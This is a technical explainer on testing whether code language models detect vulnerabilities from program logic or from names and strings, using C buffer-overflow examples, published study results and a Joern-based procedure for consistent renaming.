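# Testing whether code models need names and strings to recognise vulnerable code

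## What the test asks and the terms it needs

Language models trained on source code can read a function and report whether it has a security flaw. When the report is correct, the model may have relied on what the code does or on the words in it, such as variable names, error messages, or a parameter called `unsafe_input`. One way to find out is to replace the names and quoted text with neutral tokens such as VAR0 and STRING0, give the model both the original and the altered version, and compare its answers.

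Here is a short C function with a flaw in it:

```c
void greet_user(const char *untrusted_name)
{
    char name_buffer[16];

    strcpy(name_buffer, untrusted_name);
    printf("Welcome back, %s\n", name_buffer);
}
```

The library function `strcpy` copies characters from its second argument into its first, up to and including the null character, a zero byte that marks the end of a C string. It doesn't check whether they fit. `name_buffer` holds 16 bytes, including one for the null character, so a name longer than 15 characters runs past the end. This is a buffer overflow, and it breaks a rule for C programmers from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, *STR31-C. Guarantee that storage for strings has sufficient space for character data*. The buffer is on the stack, the region of memory that holds a running program's local variables and the address where execution continues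 after the function ends. An attacker who overwrites that address can make the program run code of their choosing, which is why MITRE's *CWE-121*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, rates the likelihood of exploitation as high.

The same function with placeholders looks like this:

```c
void FUNC0(const char *PARAM0)
{
    char VAR0[16];

    strcpy(VAR0, PARAM0);
    printf("STRING0", VAR0);
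}
```

The second version still contains the whole mechanism of the overflow: VAR0 has 16 bytes, PARAM0 points to a string of unstated length, and `strcpy` copies that string into VAR0 without any earlier check that it fits. The greeting, any sign that the string is a person's name, and the word "untrusted" are gone. Losing "untrusted" matters because the overflow would never happen if every caller passed a short fixed string, and only the original parameter name hints that callers do otherwise.

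### Vulnerabilities, names and the models that read them

NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *vulnerability* in its glossary as a weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The tests discussed here concern weaknesses in implementation, mostly in one function at a time.

An identifier is a name that a programmer gives to a variable, parameter, function, field or type. A string literal is text between quotation marks in the code, such as a message, a format string or a database query. In the example, `name_buffer` is an identifier and the welcome message is a string literal. `strcpy` is also an identifier, but it is the C library's name for a particular operation, so replacing it would hide the operation.

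The test covers two kinds of model. A fine-tuned detector is a code model that has learned general patterns from a large body of code and is then trained further on functions labelled vulnerable or not vulnerable. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained several of these on 5,431 vulnerable and 5,431 non-vulnerable functions. A prompted model is a general language model that gets no such further training. Li and colleagues asked theirs for a yes or no answer on whether the function was vulnerable, in some runs after showing it four worked examples.

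Trained detectors and prompted models can both learn to associate certain words with vulnerable code, but they do so by different routes. Suppose that most of the vulnerable functions in a detector's training set come from one image-processing library. Words like `pixel` and `scanline` will then correlate with the label "vulnerable", and the detector can lower its training error by learning that correlation. Such a word is called a lexical shortcut because it correlates with the label in the training data but does not make the code vulnerable or safe. A prompted model can learn similar associations without a labelled set, because it was trained on a great deal of code and writing about code, in which some names appear near security bugs more often than others.

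### Why renaming leaves the program as it was

A C compiler uses a local variable's name only to work out which declaration each use refers to. The running program uses memory locations and registers instead. If a programmer changes `name_buffer` to `VAR0` at the declaration and at every use, each use still refers to the same 16 bytes. Missing one use would leave a name with no declaration, and the code would not compile. Choosing a name that another variable already has could make a use refer to the wrong variable. Consistent renaming, which logicians and compiler writers call alpha-renaming, avoids both mistakes, so the program behaves as before.

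Local variables and parameters are easy to rename because of their scope, the stretch of code in which a name holds. Under the C standard, which Shape of Code reproduces with a commentary, the scope of a name declared inside a block ends with that block, and the scope of a parameter ends with the function's body. No code elsewhere can refer to `name_buffer`, so renaming it cannot break other code. Other functions call `greet_user` by name, however, so renaming that function requires changing those calls too.

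Replacing string literals, unlike renaming identifiers, can change what a program does. The placeholder version above prints STRING0 where the original printed a greeting. That doesn't affect the overflow, but in another function the text of a string might be the flaw, as with a badly built database query. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), whose Face/Off framework tests models by renaming identifiers, leave literals unchanged to preserve behaviour. Tests that also replace strings remove more of the wording but are less certain to preserve behaviour.

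### What "understanding" can mean here

The placeholder test produces yes-or-no answers, so it can measure only part of understanding. In this limited sense, a model understands a vulnerability if its answer depends on the operations and data flow that cause the flaw and does not change with words irrelevant to the flaw. Data flow is the route that values take through a program, in this case from PARAM0 through `strcpy` into VAR0.

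Renaming checks only whether the answer ignores irrelevant words. To see what else the definition demands, add one line to `greet_user`, just before the copy:

```c
    if (strlen(untrusted_name) >= sizeof(name_buffer)) return;
```

The function now stops whenever the name is too long, which removes the overflow, but it still contains every word that suggests a vulnerability. A model that recognises the flaw should label this version safe, and should still label the unrepaired version vulnerable when placeholders replace the names. A crude detector that flags any function containing `strcpy` would give the same answers after renaming, but it would wrongly flag the repaired function.

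Researchers tend to emphasise steadiness. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Names Disappear* that a model that truly understands a program's intent should behave the same when names change but the program's meaning does not. *LLMxCPG* (2025), which presents a vulnerability detector, treats consistent performance under such changes as a sign that a model has captured the basic pattern of a vulnerability rather than surface features of the code. Steadiness is necessary for understanding in the working sense, at least where the words really are irrelevant, but the `strcpy` detector shows that it is not sufficient.

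The working definition is also much narrower than the everyday sense. A person who understood `greet_user` could say what it is for, describe how an attacker would reach it and rewrite it safely, but the definition requires none of this. Some of it may be impossible without names. When Le and colleagues renamed everything in a Minesweeper program, GPT-4o described the grid updates line by line and never mentioned the game. That omission is weak evidence about whether a model can spot a write past the end of an array, because an overflow like the one in `greet_user` does not depend on the words that help convey a program's purpose.

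### Names as honest evidence

A good model can make use of names, because programmers choose them to tell the next reader what the code does. Sometimes they are the only documentation. *How Developers Choose Names* (Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2021) reports from earlier work that about a third of the tokens in large open-source projects are identifiers. In the paper's own experiments, the median chance that two developers would pick the same name in the same situation was only 6.9%, though most developers could usually understand a name somebody else had picked. A detector that has learned to associate a flaw with one particular word will therefore often encounter the same flaw in code that uses a different word.

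Human readers also use names to find bugs. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018) asked 88 Java developers to find defects in short programs. When the code compiled but did the wrong thing, developers found the defect about 14% faster with long descriptive names than with short ones. The advantage disappeared when they were looking for a syntax error, such as a missing bracket. The study shows that names help with the kind of reading that finding bugs requires, but not that people are unable to find bugs without them. The result is about speed among developers who found the defect, and even the short names were ordinary words like `input` and `result`.

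Avidan and Feitelson, in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, came closer to a placeholder test for people. Nine professional developers tried to understand six methods taken from production code, either with the original names or with single letters in their place. Parameter names mattered more than the names of local variables. In three of the six methods the letters made no significant difference, which the researchers attributed to poor or even misleading original names. With nine participants the finding is suggestive at best, but it suggests that the effect of removing names depends on how good they were, which also applies to models.

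Some bugs also exist only in the names. *Syntax Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of small models that repair code, gives the example of a programmer who writes `studentCount` where `courseCount` was the right variable. If the two are renamed VAR_1 and VAR_2, the mistake may be invisible to models and people alike. When a model misses the bug after renaming, the cause is missing evidence rather than a failure to understand the code.

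This is why the working definition is limited to words that have no bearing on the flaw, and that condition is the hard part to apply. The word "untrusted" in `greet_user` is a borderline case. It has no effect on what `strcpy` does, but it is fair evidence about what callers pass in, which can't be determined from the function alone. If the word were removed, a security reviewer could reasonably become slightly less sure that the function is vulnerable, but declaring it safe would mean missing a visible unchecked copy. Shen and colleagues similarly expect models to use names, and ask whether that reliance stays in proportion when names are missing or contradict the code.

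### Counting the answers

A detector can be wrong in two ways, and renaming can affect them differently. The false negative rate is the share of vulnerable functions that the model calls safe. The false positive rate is the share of safe functions that the model calls vulnerable. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of vulnerable functions caught and the share of safe functions cleared, which comes to the same thing as

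balanced accuracy = 100% − (false negative rate + false positive rate) / 2

The counts below are invented. They describe a model tested on 100 vulnerable and 1,000 safe functions, first with their original names and then with placeholders.

| | Original names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, flagged | 80 | 72 |
| Vulnerable, called safe | 20 | 28 |
| Safe, flagged | 300 | 240 |
| Safe, cleared | 700 | 760 |
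| False negative rate | 20% | 28% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 24% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 74% |

Balanced accuracy has hardly changed, but the model now misses eight more vulnerabilities and raises 60 fewer false alarms. It labels fewer functions "vulnerable", and most of that shift is lost in the average. Changes to individual answers can also be lost in the rates. Eight extra misses may mean that eight answers changed, or that 18 vulnerable functions went from flagged to missed while ten went from missed to flagged. Since the working definition is about whether an answer changes, a tester needs to compare the two answers for each function as well as the totals.

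Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor measure here because vulnerable functions are rare. The main test set of Li and colleagues has 694 vulnerable functions and 22,450 others, so a program that labelled every function safe would score 97% without finding any vulnerabilities. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing. Li and colleagues chose balanced accuracy as their main measure for this reason.

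### Three uses of placeholders

Abstraction means replacing the identifiers and literals throughout a piece of code with placeholders. It is also called normalization or anonymous naming. People do it for three different purposes, and a result obtained for one purpose does not transfer directly to another.

Some researchers replace the names in training code with neutral tokens to change what a model learns. CodeXGLUE, a widely used collection of code datasets, includes code with tokens such as VAR_1 and METHOD_2 in place of names, and *Syntax Is Not Enough* notes that this gives a model a smaller vocabulary to learn. A related technique varies the names for the same purpose. *VulnScout-C* (2026) trains its C-code detector on samples whose identifiers are renamed at random, but consistently within each sample, so that the model sees less of any fixed pattern.

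The test changes only the input, not the model, so the model's training data matters. A detector trained on code with natural names may change its answers when those names are replaced with placeholders such as VAR_1 and METHOD_2, simply because such code is unfamiliar. This is less of a concern for a detector trained on placeholder code.

The remaining use is privacy. Li and colleagues motivate their own test with developers who mask the names in their code before giving it to a model for analysis. A company that does this wants to know how much the masked code still reveals about its business and how many vulnerabilities the model will miss because of the masking, so the false negative rate matters more to it than the average. It has little reason to care whether the model understands the code.

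## Choosing which names and strings to replace

For each kind of word in the code, a tester has to ask whether replacing it could change what the program does and whether the word is evidence of the flaw. Most local variable names are easy to replace because the answer to both questions is no. Strings are the hardest case because the string itself is sometimes the flaw.

### Names inside and outside the function

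Local variables and parameters are the safest names to replace, but renaming them can still break code. A C macro, which is text that the compiler pastes into the code before compiling it, may refer to a local variable by name and will break if that variable is renamed. In Python, a caller can pass an argument by naming the parameter, so renaming a parameter means changing those calls too. These names indicate what a value is for, as `is_admin` does, and sometimes where it came from, as `untrusted_name` did in `greet_user`, but not whether the code checks the value.

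A function's name usually describes its purpose. *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (2023) reports that hiding the names of defined functions lowered models' performance more than hiding the names of the functions they call, especially in code search, where a model matches code to a description. Whether code contains an overflow depends less on the function's purpose, so hiding its name may affect vulnerability detection less. Similarly, Shen and colleagues found that names mattered less in type inference when the model could work out the type from nearby code.

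Some names reveal whether the code is vulnerable. Mazuera-Rozo, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow or Deep?*, mention a file called `CWE401_Memory_Leak__destructor_01_bad.cpp` from Juliet, a suite of synthetic programs for testing security tools. A function name in that style gives the model the function's label, so a tester should always replace it.

The names of library functions such as `strcpy` should stay, but the names of a project's own helpers are harder to decide on. If the function under test calls `check_length(name)` and the helper's body is in another file, the helper's name may be the only evidence that a check takes place. That evidence is weak, because the helper might only log a warning. A tester who replaces the helper's name can supply its body instead. *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for searching C and C++ code, found that helper definitions became essential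 to working out what the main function does once descriptive names were gone.

Renaming a field or type can affect more than one function. A field such as `packet->capacity` belongs to a structure declared elsewhere, so a tester must rename it wherever the program uses that structure, and can't rename it at all if the structure comes from a library. Built-in types should stay, because the range of a value can decide whether a length check works. An `int` can be negative, for example, and an `unsigned char` normally can't exceed 255. A project's own type name may be the only clue to that range. If `TYPE0` replaces `u8`, a reader who can't see the declaration no longer knows which values are possible. The models in *CLARC* also relied heavily on the names of custom types. Once random names replaced the originals, code that used such types became harder for the models to find than simpler code.

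### Comments and numbers

Removing comments doesn't change what a C program does, but comments can influence a model, for instance when a programmer has written "TODO: check the length". It is best to remove comments and rename variables in separate steps, because a tester who does both at once can't tell which change affected the model's answer. *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) removes comments in one version of its test set, inserts comments in another, and renames parameters and variables to VAR0, VAR1 and so on in a third. All of its models were unstable under changes of this kind.

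Models can also use numbers as shortcuts. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) examined a dataset of 39,757 code snippets, 26% of them labelled vulnerable. Of the 116 buffers of 32 bytes, 115 were in safe snippets, as were 96 of the 100 buffers of 1,024 bytes. A model could learn from this that a 32-byte buffer is safe, although the size of a buffer doesn't by itself make C code safe.

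Replacing the numbers causes a worse problem, however, because once a buffer's size is INT0, nobody can tell whether the data fits. A tester who suspects that a model is relying on particular numbers would do better to change them consistently, for example by enlarging both a buffer and the limit that protects it.

### When the string is the flaw

The function below builds a label from a user's name. `sprintf` works like `printf` but writes its output into memory, here a 16-byte buffer. Suppose callers pass names of up to 64 characters.

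```c
void make_label(const char *name)
{
    char label[16];

    sprintf(label, "user=%s", name);
    puts(label);
}
```

The `%s` in the format string stands for the whole name, so the output needs 5 bytes for `user=`, up to 64 for the name and 1 for the null character, for a maximum of 70 bytes. Any name longer than 10 characters overflows the buffer.

Now change the format to `"user=%.8s"`. The `.8` is a precision, which limits the output to the first eight characters of the name. The function needs at most 5 + 8 + 1 = 14 bytes, and it is safe. With placeholders, both versions become this:

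```c
void FUNC0(const char *PARAM0)
{
    char VAR0[16];

    sprintf(VAR0, "STRING0", PARAM0);
    puts(VAR0);
}
```

The two functions are now the same text with opposite labels. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text must either raise a false alarm on the safe version or miss the overflow in the vulnerable one. Answering at random doesn't help, because a model that flags the text with probability *p* catches the vulnerable version with probability *p* and clears the safe one with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected balanced accuracy is 50% whatever *p* is. A perfect detector would fall from 100% to 50% on such pairs, and a careless tester would conclude that it had been relying on words.

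The placeholder version is safe as written, because `"STRING0"` contains no `%s`. The call ignores the name and writes seven characters and a null. A model that reasons correctly about this code will answer "safe" and be scored as missing a vulnerability.

The pair is realistic, since the string-storage rule from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) includes a 128-byte buffer that `"%s.txt"` can overflow but `"%.123s.txt"` cannot. For `fscanf`, which reads input, the rule shows that `"%s"` is unsafe with a 1,024-byte buffer and `"%1023s"` is safe.

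One remedy is to replace the words in a format string but keep the codes that begin with a percent sign. A replacement of a different length can still make safe code vulnerable. `"STRING0%.8s"` needs 7 + 8 + 1 = 16 bytes and exactly fills the buffer, but `"STRING10%.8s"`, the replacement for the eleventh string in a file, needs 17 and overflows it. Filler of the same length as the original, such as `"xxxx=%.8s"`, avoids this.

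Database queries raise the same difficulty, because one letter inside a string can determine whether a program is vulnerable. The documentation for SQLite, a widely used database engine, shows a program inserting text into a query with the format `"INSERT INTO table VALUES('%q')"`. SQLite's own `%q` code doubles every apostrophe in the text so that the database reads it as part of the value. With `%s` instead, an apostrophe in the text ends the value early, and an attacker can write SQL commands after it, which is called SQL injection.

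With a hard-coded password, the name and the string work together. In `strcmp(password, "swordfish") == 0`, the program compares what the user typed with a password that anyone who obtains the program can extract. Replace only the string, and the parameter's name still reveals the flaw. Replace both, and the result is `strcmp(PARAM0, "STRING0") == 0`, which is also what a harmless test for the command "quit" would become. (A real password is also a secret that its owner may want to mask, but that is a question of privacy.)

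Shen and colleagues avoid these problems by leaving strings unchanged, whereas Li and colleagues (2025) replace strings along with variables and parameters. Anyone who replaces strings should search the altered dataset for identical functions with opposite labels. That search finds an affected function only if its counterpart is also in the dataset. Replacing `"user=%s"` removes the evidence of an overflow that depends on it, even if the dataset doesn't contain the repaired version.

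### One token, tokens by kind or numbered tokens

The tester must also choose the form of the placeholders, which can be a single token for every name, a token for each kind of name, or numbered tokens that keep different names apart. A function might receive some data and two lengths, `header_len` and `body_len`, and copy data into a 16-byte buffer. The safe and flawed versions both check `header_len`, but the safe version copies `header_len` bytes and the flawed version copies `body_len` bytes.

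| Scheme | Safe version | Flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `if (header_len <= 16) memcpy(buf, src, header_len);` | `if (header_len <= 16) memcpy(buf, src, body_len);` |
| One token | `if (ID <= 16) memcpy(ID, ID, ID);` | `if (ID <= 16) memcpy(ID, ID, ID);` |
| By kind | `if (PARAM <= 16) memcpy(VAR, PARAM, PARAM);` | `if (PARAM <= 16) memcpy(VAR, PARAM, PARAM);` |
| Numbered | `if (PARAM1 <= 16) memcpy(VAR0, PARAM0, PARAM1);` | `if (PARAM1 <= 16) memcpy(VAR0, PARAM0, PARAM2);` |

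Replacing the two lengths with the same token removes the flaw, because the flaw is that they are different variables. Only the numbered scheme renames variables consistently. The other two give several parameters the same name, so the resulting text wouldn't compile.

Numbered neutral names still contain hints. PARAM1 is recognisably a parameter, and VAR30 suggests a long function. *CLARC* tests random names as well as neutral ones to remove these hints. Random names are a useful second condition, though they may be less familiar to a model than VAR0.

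### Placeholders in detector training

Numbered names were first used in this field to prepare training data. Li, Zou and colleagues (2018) describe *VulDeePecker* as the first use of deep learning to detect vulnerabilities. Their system collects the lines that affect, or depend on, the arguments of a library call and joins them into a "code gadget". It deletes comments and renames the programmer's variables VAR1, VAR2 and so on, and the programmer's functions FUN1, FUN2 and so on. It keeps the names of library calls, of which it recognises 6,045. Numbering restarts in each gadget, so VAR1 can stand for different variables in different gadgets. A successor, *μVulDeePecker* (2020), also normalises its gadgets before training.

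VulDeePecker still relied on shortcuts after names were replaced with symbolic ones. When *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* retrained the system on snippets that also had tokens for numbers, INT1 was among the ten most influential tokens in 70.8% of the snippets. A linear classifier using only runs of three tokens caught 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker at the same false positive rate of 2.9%. VulDeePecker was probably matching combinations of tokens, like the linear classifier, rather than following the order of operations.

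Mazuera-Rozo and colleagues compared several placeholder schemes (R0 to R4). They trained a random forest, whose only input was how often each token occurs, as well as convolutional (CNN) and recurrent (RNN) neural networks. One of their datasets pairs C and C++ functions from GitHub before and after a security fix. Whenever two functions became identical under a scheme but had opposite labels, they removed both. They also removed exact copies. The table gives the number of functions left and each model's F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) and recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags).

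| Scheme | What the model sees | Functions left | Random forest | CNN | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | One token for all identifiers, one for all literals | 164,919 | 62.77% | 63.43% | 53.41% |
| R1 | Tokens by kind, such as function, parameter, variable, string, integer | 166,187 | 59.81% | 65.65% | 25.49% |
| R2 | R1, but one-digit numbers stay | 167,280 | 61.31% | 61.92% | 65.43% |
| R3 | R1 with numbered identifiers | 172,421 | 69.12% | 62.17% | 76.25% |
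| R4 | R2 with numbered identifiers | 173,498 | 69.03% | 63.98% | 41.83% |

The counts are more informative than the scores. Under R3, 6,234 fewer functions have a twin with the opposite label than under R1, while keeping one-digit numbers reduces the count by only about 1,100. So in real fixes, knowing which variable is which matters more often than knowing a small number. R2 and R4 would still hide the 16 in `make_label`, because it has two digits.

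Mazuera-Rozo and colleagues warn against comparing scores between schemes, since each scheme leaves a slightly different dataset. Removing the contradictory functions also makes the coarser schemes look better than they are, because they produce more of these functions. The scores are also poor. About half of the functions are vulnerable, so a program that flagged every one would have an F1 of about 67%, and only three of the fifteen results above are higher. R4 contains everything in R3 and more, so missing information can't explain why the RNN's score fell from 76.25% with R3 to 41.83% with R4. Its accuracy with R4 was 50.84%, about the same as a coin toss, which suggests that training failed.

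Numbering raised the random forest's score by about nine points over R1. The forest only counts tokens, so it can't have used the numbers to trace data flow by following one variable through the code. It may have learned that functions with many variables are more often vulnerable.

On the Juliet programs, every model was almost perfect under every scheme. The researchers found that nearly all the safe functions contained the C keyword `static`, which no scheme replaces. A detector that relied on this shortcut, which is neither a name nor a string, would easily pass a placeholder test.

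Later work still numbered variables but treated other names and strings more selectively. In *RealVul*, Cao, Liao and Shang (2024) train language models to find vulnerabilities in PHP code, which is used for web applications. They rename variables var0, var1 and so on, arguing that a variable's name doesn't show whether its contents are dangerous. They keep the names of functions that programmers define, because those names show what the functions do. They filter strings by keyword to remove what they consider unnecessary, such as long stretches of HTML. In their published examples, they also name the suspect variable `$taint` and add a comment marking the line where it could do harm.

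Cao and colleagues measured the effect of this normalization by training and testing five models with and without it on cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's text run as a script in another user's browser. The figures are F1 scores. In the random split, training and test samples could come from the same project.

| Model | Random split, original | Random split, normalized | Unseen projects, original | Unseen projects, normalized |
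|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 73.16 | 83.68 | 67.20 | 68.87 |
| StarCoder2-7b | 72.94 | 80.75 | 51.24 | 60.27 |
| StarCoder2-3b | 72.83 | 79.28 | 72.00 | 66.67 |
| CodeT5p-770m | 71.40 | 79.10 | 64.08 | 69.86 |
| CodeT5-base | 65.26 | 79.32 | 55.94 | 59.76 |

Normalization helped in nine of the ten comparisons. The average gain was 9.3 points on the random split but only 3.0 on unseen projects, where StarCoder2-3b lost more than five points. If normalization helped mainly by stopping models from memorising one project's vocabulary, the gain should have been larger on unseen projects. Perhaps it also makes samples from the same project look more alike, which would help on the random split. The experiment changes names and strings together, so it can't show which mattered.

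The string filter is risky here because a string that looks like page decoration may determine whether the code is labelled vulnerable. For example, PHP's `htmlspecialchars` makes text safe to place between quotation marks in an HTML tag, but if the surrounding HTML has no quotation marks, an attacker can still add a script to the tag.

Groppe, Groppe and Möller (2024) go further and remove variable names. In *Variables are a Curse in Software Vulnerability Prediction*, they argue that the unlimited choice of names leads models to learn the text of code instead of its function, and they report better predictions without the names. Training on symbols also seems to make a detector less sensitive to renaming. When *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025) changed identifier names, precision fell by more than 67% for LineVul, which takes ordinary code as input, and by 6.7% for SySeVR, which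 converts names to symbols as VulDeePecker does. The smaller drop is to be expected, because SySeVR's preprocessing discards most of the new names before they reach the model.

### Matching the replacement to the question

Each choice below allows a different conclusion. Except in the last row, the names are numbered and library calls stay as they are.

| Replace | Leave alone | Question the test can answer |
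|---|---|---|
| Local variables and parameters | Everything else | Does the answer depend on the words chosen for values inside the function? |
| The function's own name | Everything else | Does the answer depend on the function's stated purpose, or on a label hidden in its name? |
| Names of the project's helper functions | Everything else | Does the model trust a helper's name? Supply the helper's body, or a changed answer may only reflect lost evidence. |
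| Fields and the project's own types | Built-in and library types | Does the model need descriptive names for data structures? Supply the declarations. |
| Comments | All code | Does the model react to programmers' remarks? |
| Words inside strings, with filler of equal length | Format codes and SQL syntax | Does the wording of messages affect the answer? |
| Whole strings | Everything else | How much accuracy does masking strings cost? The result can't separate shortcuts from lost evidence. |
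| Numbers, changed consistently | Whether the data fits | Has the model learned that particular sizes are safe or dangerous? |
| All identifiers and literals, with one token for each group | Keywords and punctuation | How well can a model trained on such text predict the label from the code's outline alone? |

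## Replacing names and strings with Joern and checking the result

The obvious way to rename a variable is to search for the word and replace it, but this goes wrong on ordinary C code. Take the parameter `name` in this function:

```c
void show_user(const struct user *name)
{
    printf("name: %s\n", name->name);
}
```

The word `name` occurs four times, but only two of these are the parameter. One is part of a message, and the last is a field of the structure `user`. Replacing all four with PARAM0 changes the message and stops the code from compiling, because the structure has no field called PARAM0. To avoid this, a tester needs to know which declaration each name refers to.

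### How Joern represents a function

Joern is an open-source platform that turns source code into a searchable graph. It accepts incomplete code and doesn't need a working build, which suits vulnerability datasets because they often contain single functions cut out of their projects.

The graph is called a code property graph. Joern's *Code Property Graph* explains that nodes stand for parts of the program, edges have a label and a direction, and each node has properties such as a name or a type. The graph combines the program's syntax tree, which shows how the code breaks down into smaller parts, with its control flow and data flow. Its inventors wanted to search for vulnerabilities in C system code, especially the Linux kernel. Renaming needs only the syntax tree and one kind of edge.

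The function from the previous section with the `sprintf` overflow will serve as the example:

```c
void make_label(const char *name)
{
    char label[16];

    sprintf(label, "user=%s", name);
    puts(label);
}
```

Yamaguchi, Lottmann and colleagues, in *Code Property Graph Specification 1.1*, define the node types that matter here.

| Node type | What it stands for | In `make_label` |
|---|---|---|
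| METHOD | A function | `make_label` |
| METHOD_PARAMETER_IN | A parameter | `const char *name` |
| LOCAL | The declaration of a local variable | `char label[16]` |
| IDENTIFIER | A use of a variable by name | `label` and `name` in the call to `sprintf`, `label` in the call to `puts` |
| LITERAL | A constant written in the code | `"user=%s"` |
| CALL | A call | `sprintf(...)` and `puts(...)` |

A REF edge runs from each identifier to the declaration it refers to. Here, two REF edges lead from the uses of `label` to its declaration, and one leads from the use of `name` to the parameter. Fields have a separate node type, FIELD_IDENTIFIER, so the second `name` in `name->name` can't be mistaken for the parameter.

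However, the graph doesn't match the text one for one. Joern treats built-in operators as calls, so a list of calls includes assignments and multiplications. A declaration with a starting value, such as `int y = 2*x;`, produces both a LOCAL node for `int y` and a call for the assignment `y = 2*x`. The single `y` in the file therefore appears twice in the graph, and a script that doesn't account for this will try to replace it twice.

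### The replacement, step by step

Li and colleagues used Joern to make their replacements, but they don't mention checking the altered code when they describe this step. The procedure below also renames the function and keeps the records needed for later checks.

1. Parse the file with Joern and keep an untouched copy of the text.
2. List the function's name, its parameters and its local declarations in the order in which they appear.
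3. Give each one a numbered placeholder, such as FUNC0, PARAM0 or VAR0. Skip any placeholder that already occurs in the file.
4. Follow the REF edge from every identifier. If it leads to a declaration on the list, record an edit that replaces the identifier with that declaration's placeholder. Otherwise, leave the identifier alone. Record edits for the declarations too, and for every call or other reference to the renamed function.
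5. Collect the string literals and give each different string a numbered placeholder inside quotation marks.
6. Remove duplicate edits at the same position. Then check that the file has the expected old text at every position on the list, and stop if it doesn't.
7. Apply the edits from the end of the file backwards.
8. Save the map from placeholders to original text, with the positions.

For `make_label`, the map looks like this. Positions count characters from zero at the start of the file.

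| Placeholder | Original | Kind | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUNC0 | `make_label` | Function | 5 |
| PARAM0 | `name` | Parameter | 28, 87 |
| VAR0 | `label` | Local variable | 45, 69, 103 |
| `"STRING0"` | `"user=%s"` | String | 76 |

Working backwards matters because the placeholders differ in length from the originals. FUNC0 is five characters shorter than `make_label`. If a script made that edit first, everything after it would move five places to the left, and the edit at position 28 would overwrite the function's opening brace instead of `name`. Starting with the `label` at position 103 leaves all the earlier positions valid. The result is:

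```c
void FUNC0(const char *PARAM0)
{
    char VAR0[16];

    sprintf(VAR0, "STRING0", PARAM0);
    puts(VAR0);
}
```

As before, losing the `%s` removes the overflow, and same-length filler at position 76, such as `"xxxx=%s"`, would keep it.

Step 6 is there because positions are easy to get wrong. Yamaguchi and colleagues define a node's line and column as the start of its code. A declaration usually starts with its type, so the script still has to find the name in a declaration such as `char label[16]`. Taking the first matching word fails on `struct list *list`, because the first `list` is part of the type.

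Tabs can also shift the column numbers. In the results printed in Joern's *Syntax-Tree Queries*, a `while` after two spaces is at column 2, but a call after two tabs is at column 8, as if each tab were four characters wide. Start and end offsets would be simpler to use where Joern supplies them. The programming reference from ShiftLeft, the company behind the graph's open-source release, describes them as optional for each node. The offsets are in UTF-16 units, so a script that counts UTF-8 bytes will be one place off after a comment containing one "é".

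### Queries for each step

A user can type these queries into Joern's shell after storing the C code in a value called `code`. The queries use only steps and properties described in Joern's documentation.

```scala
importCode.c.fromString(code)

// Parameters and local variables
cpg.method("make_label").parameter.name.l
cpg.method("make_label").local.name.l

// Uses of the name "label", with their positions
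cpg.identifier.filter(_.name == "label").l

// String literals
cpg.literal.filter(_.code.startsWith("\"")).code.l

// The format passed to sprintf, which is its second argument
cpg.call("sprintf").argument(2).code.l
```

The `.l` at the end turns the result into a list, while `.toJson` produces JSON that a script in another language can read. The string query would miss a wide string such as `L"user"` because its text starts with L. The last query, adapted from one in snoopysecurity's *joern cheat sheet*, finds format strings that need more careful treatment than ordinary messages.

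The identifier query finds uses by name, so it isn't enough for renaming when two variables share a name. Joern's *Node-Type Steps* lists steps from a local variable to its file, tags and type, but none to its uses, so the renaming script should read the REF edges directly.

### Where the replacement goes wrong

The most dangerous errors produce code that still compiles. C allows an inner block to declare a variable with the same name as an outer one, which is called shadowing:

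```c
void copy_head(const char *src, int len)
{
    char dst[16];
    int n = len;

    if (n >= 16) {
        int n = 16;
        memcpy(dst, src, n);
    }
}
```

This function is safe, provided `src` points to at least `len` bytes, because the inner `n` limits the copy to 16 bytes. The correct placeholders are VAR1 for the outer `n` and VAR2 for the inner one. If a script renames both declarations correctly but looks up each use by name and takes the first match, the copy becomes `memcpy(VAR0, PARAM0, VAR1)`, which copies `len` bytes and overflows the buffer. The script has then added a vulnerability to a function labelled safe, and a model that correctly reports it will be marked wrong.

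A placeholder collision can be just as hard to see. Here VAR0 is a global variable that the project already uses as a limit:

```c
int below_limit(int n)
{
    int m = n + 1;
    return m < VAR0;
}
```

If the script renames `m` to VAR0, the last line becomes `return VAR0 < VAR0;`, which is always false. Skipping replacement names that already occur in the file prevents this.

Globals cause a different problem when their declarations are outside the extracted function. The example in Joern's *Syntax-Tree Queries* compares `x` with `MAX` but never declares `MAX`, which could be a global variable, a macro or a named constant. A script that renames every identifier would replace `MAX` with a name that exists nowhere in the project. Step 4 keeps the original name, which leaves a descriptive word in the test. A tester who has the whole project can rename the global everywhere instead.

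A structure field can be mistaken for a variable of the same name. In `struct packet p = { .len = len };`, the first `len` is a field and the second is a variable. A tester renaming the variable should change only the second `len`, unless they are also renaming the field throughout the program.

Macros can make the graph differ from the source text. Joern's *CCpgGenerator* uses the parser and preprocessor from Eclipse CDT, a set of C and C++ development tools, so the graph may contain a variable that came from a macro and isn't written at that place in the function. A macro can also turn a variable's name into output:

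```c
#define SHOW(x) printf(#x " = %d\n", x)
```

In a C macro, `#x` inserts the text of the argument `x` as a string, so renaming a variable can change what the program prints. If `SHOW` uses `#x` to print a variable's name and value, `SHOW(count)` prints `count = 3` before renaming and `VAR0 = 3` after. Expanding all macros before the test prevents this but gives the model less natural code, so the tester should also expand them in the original version.

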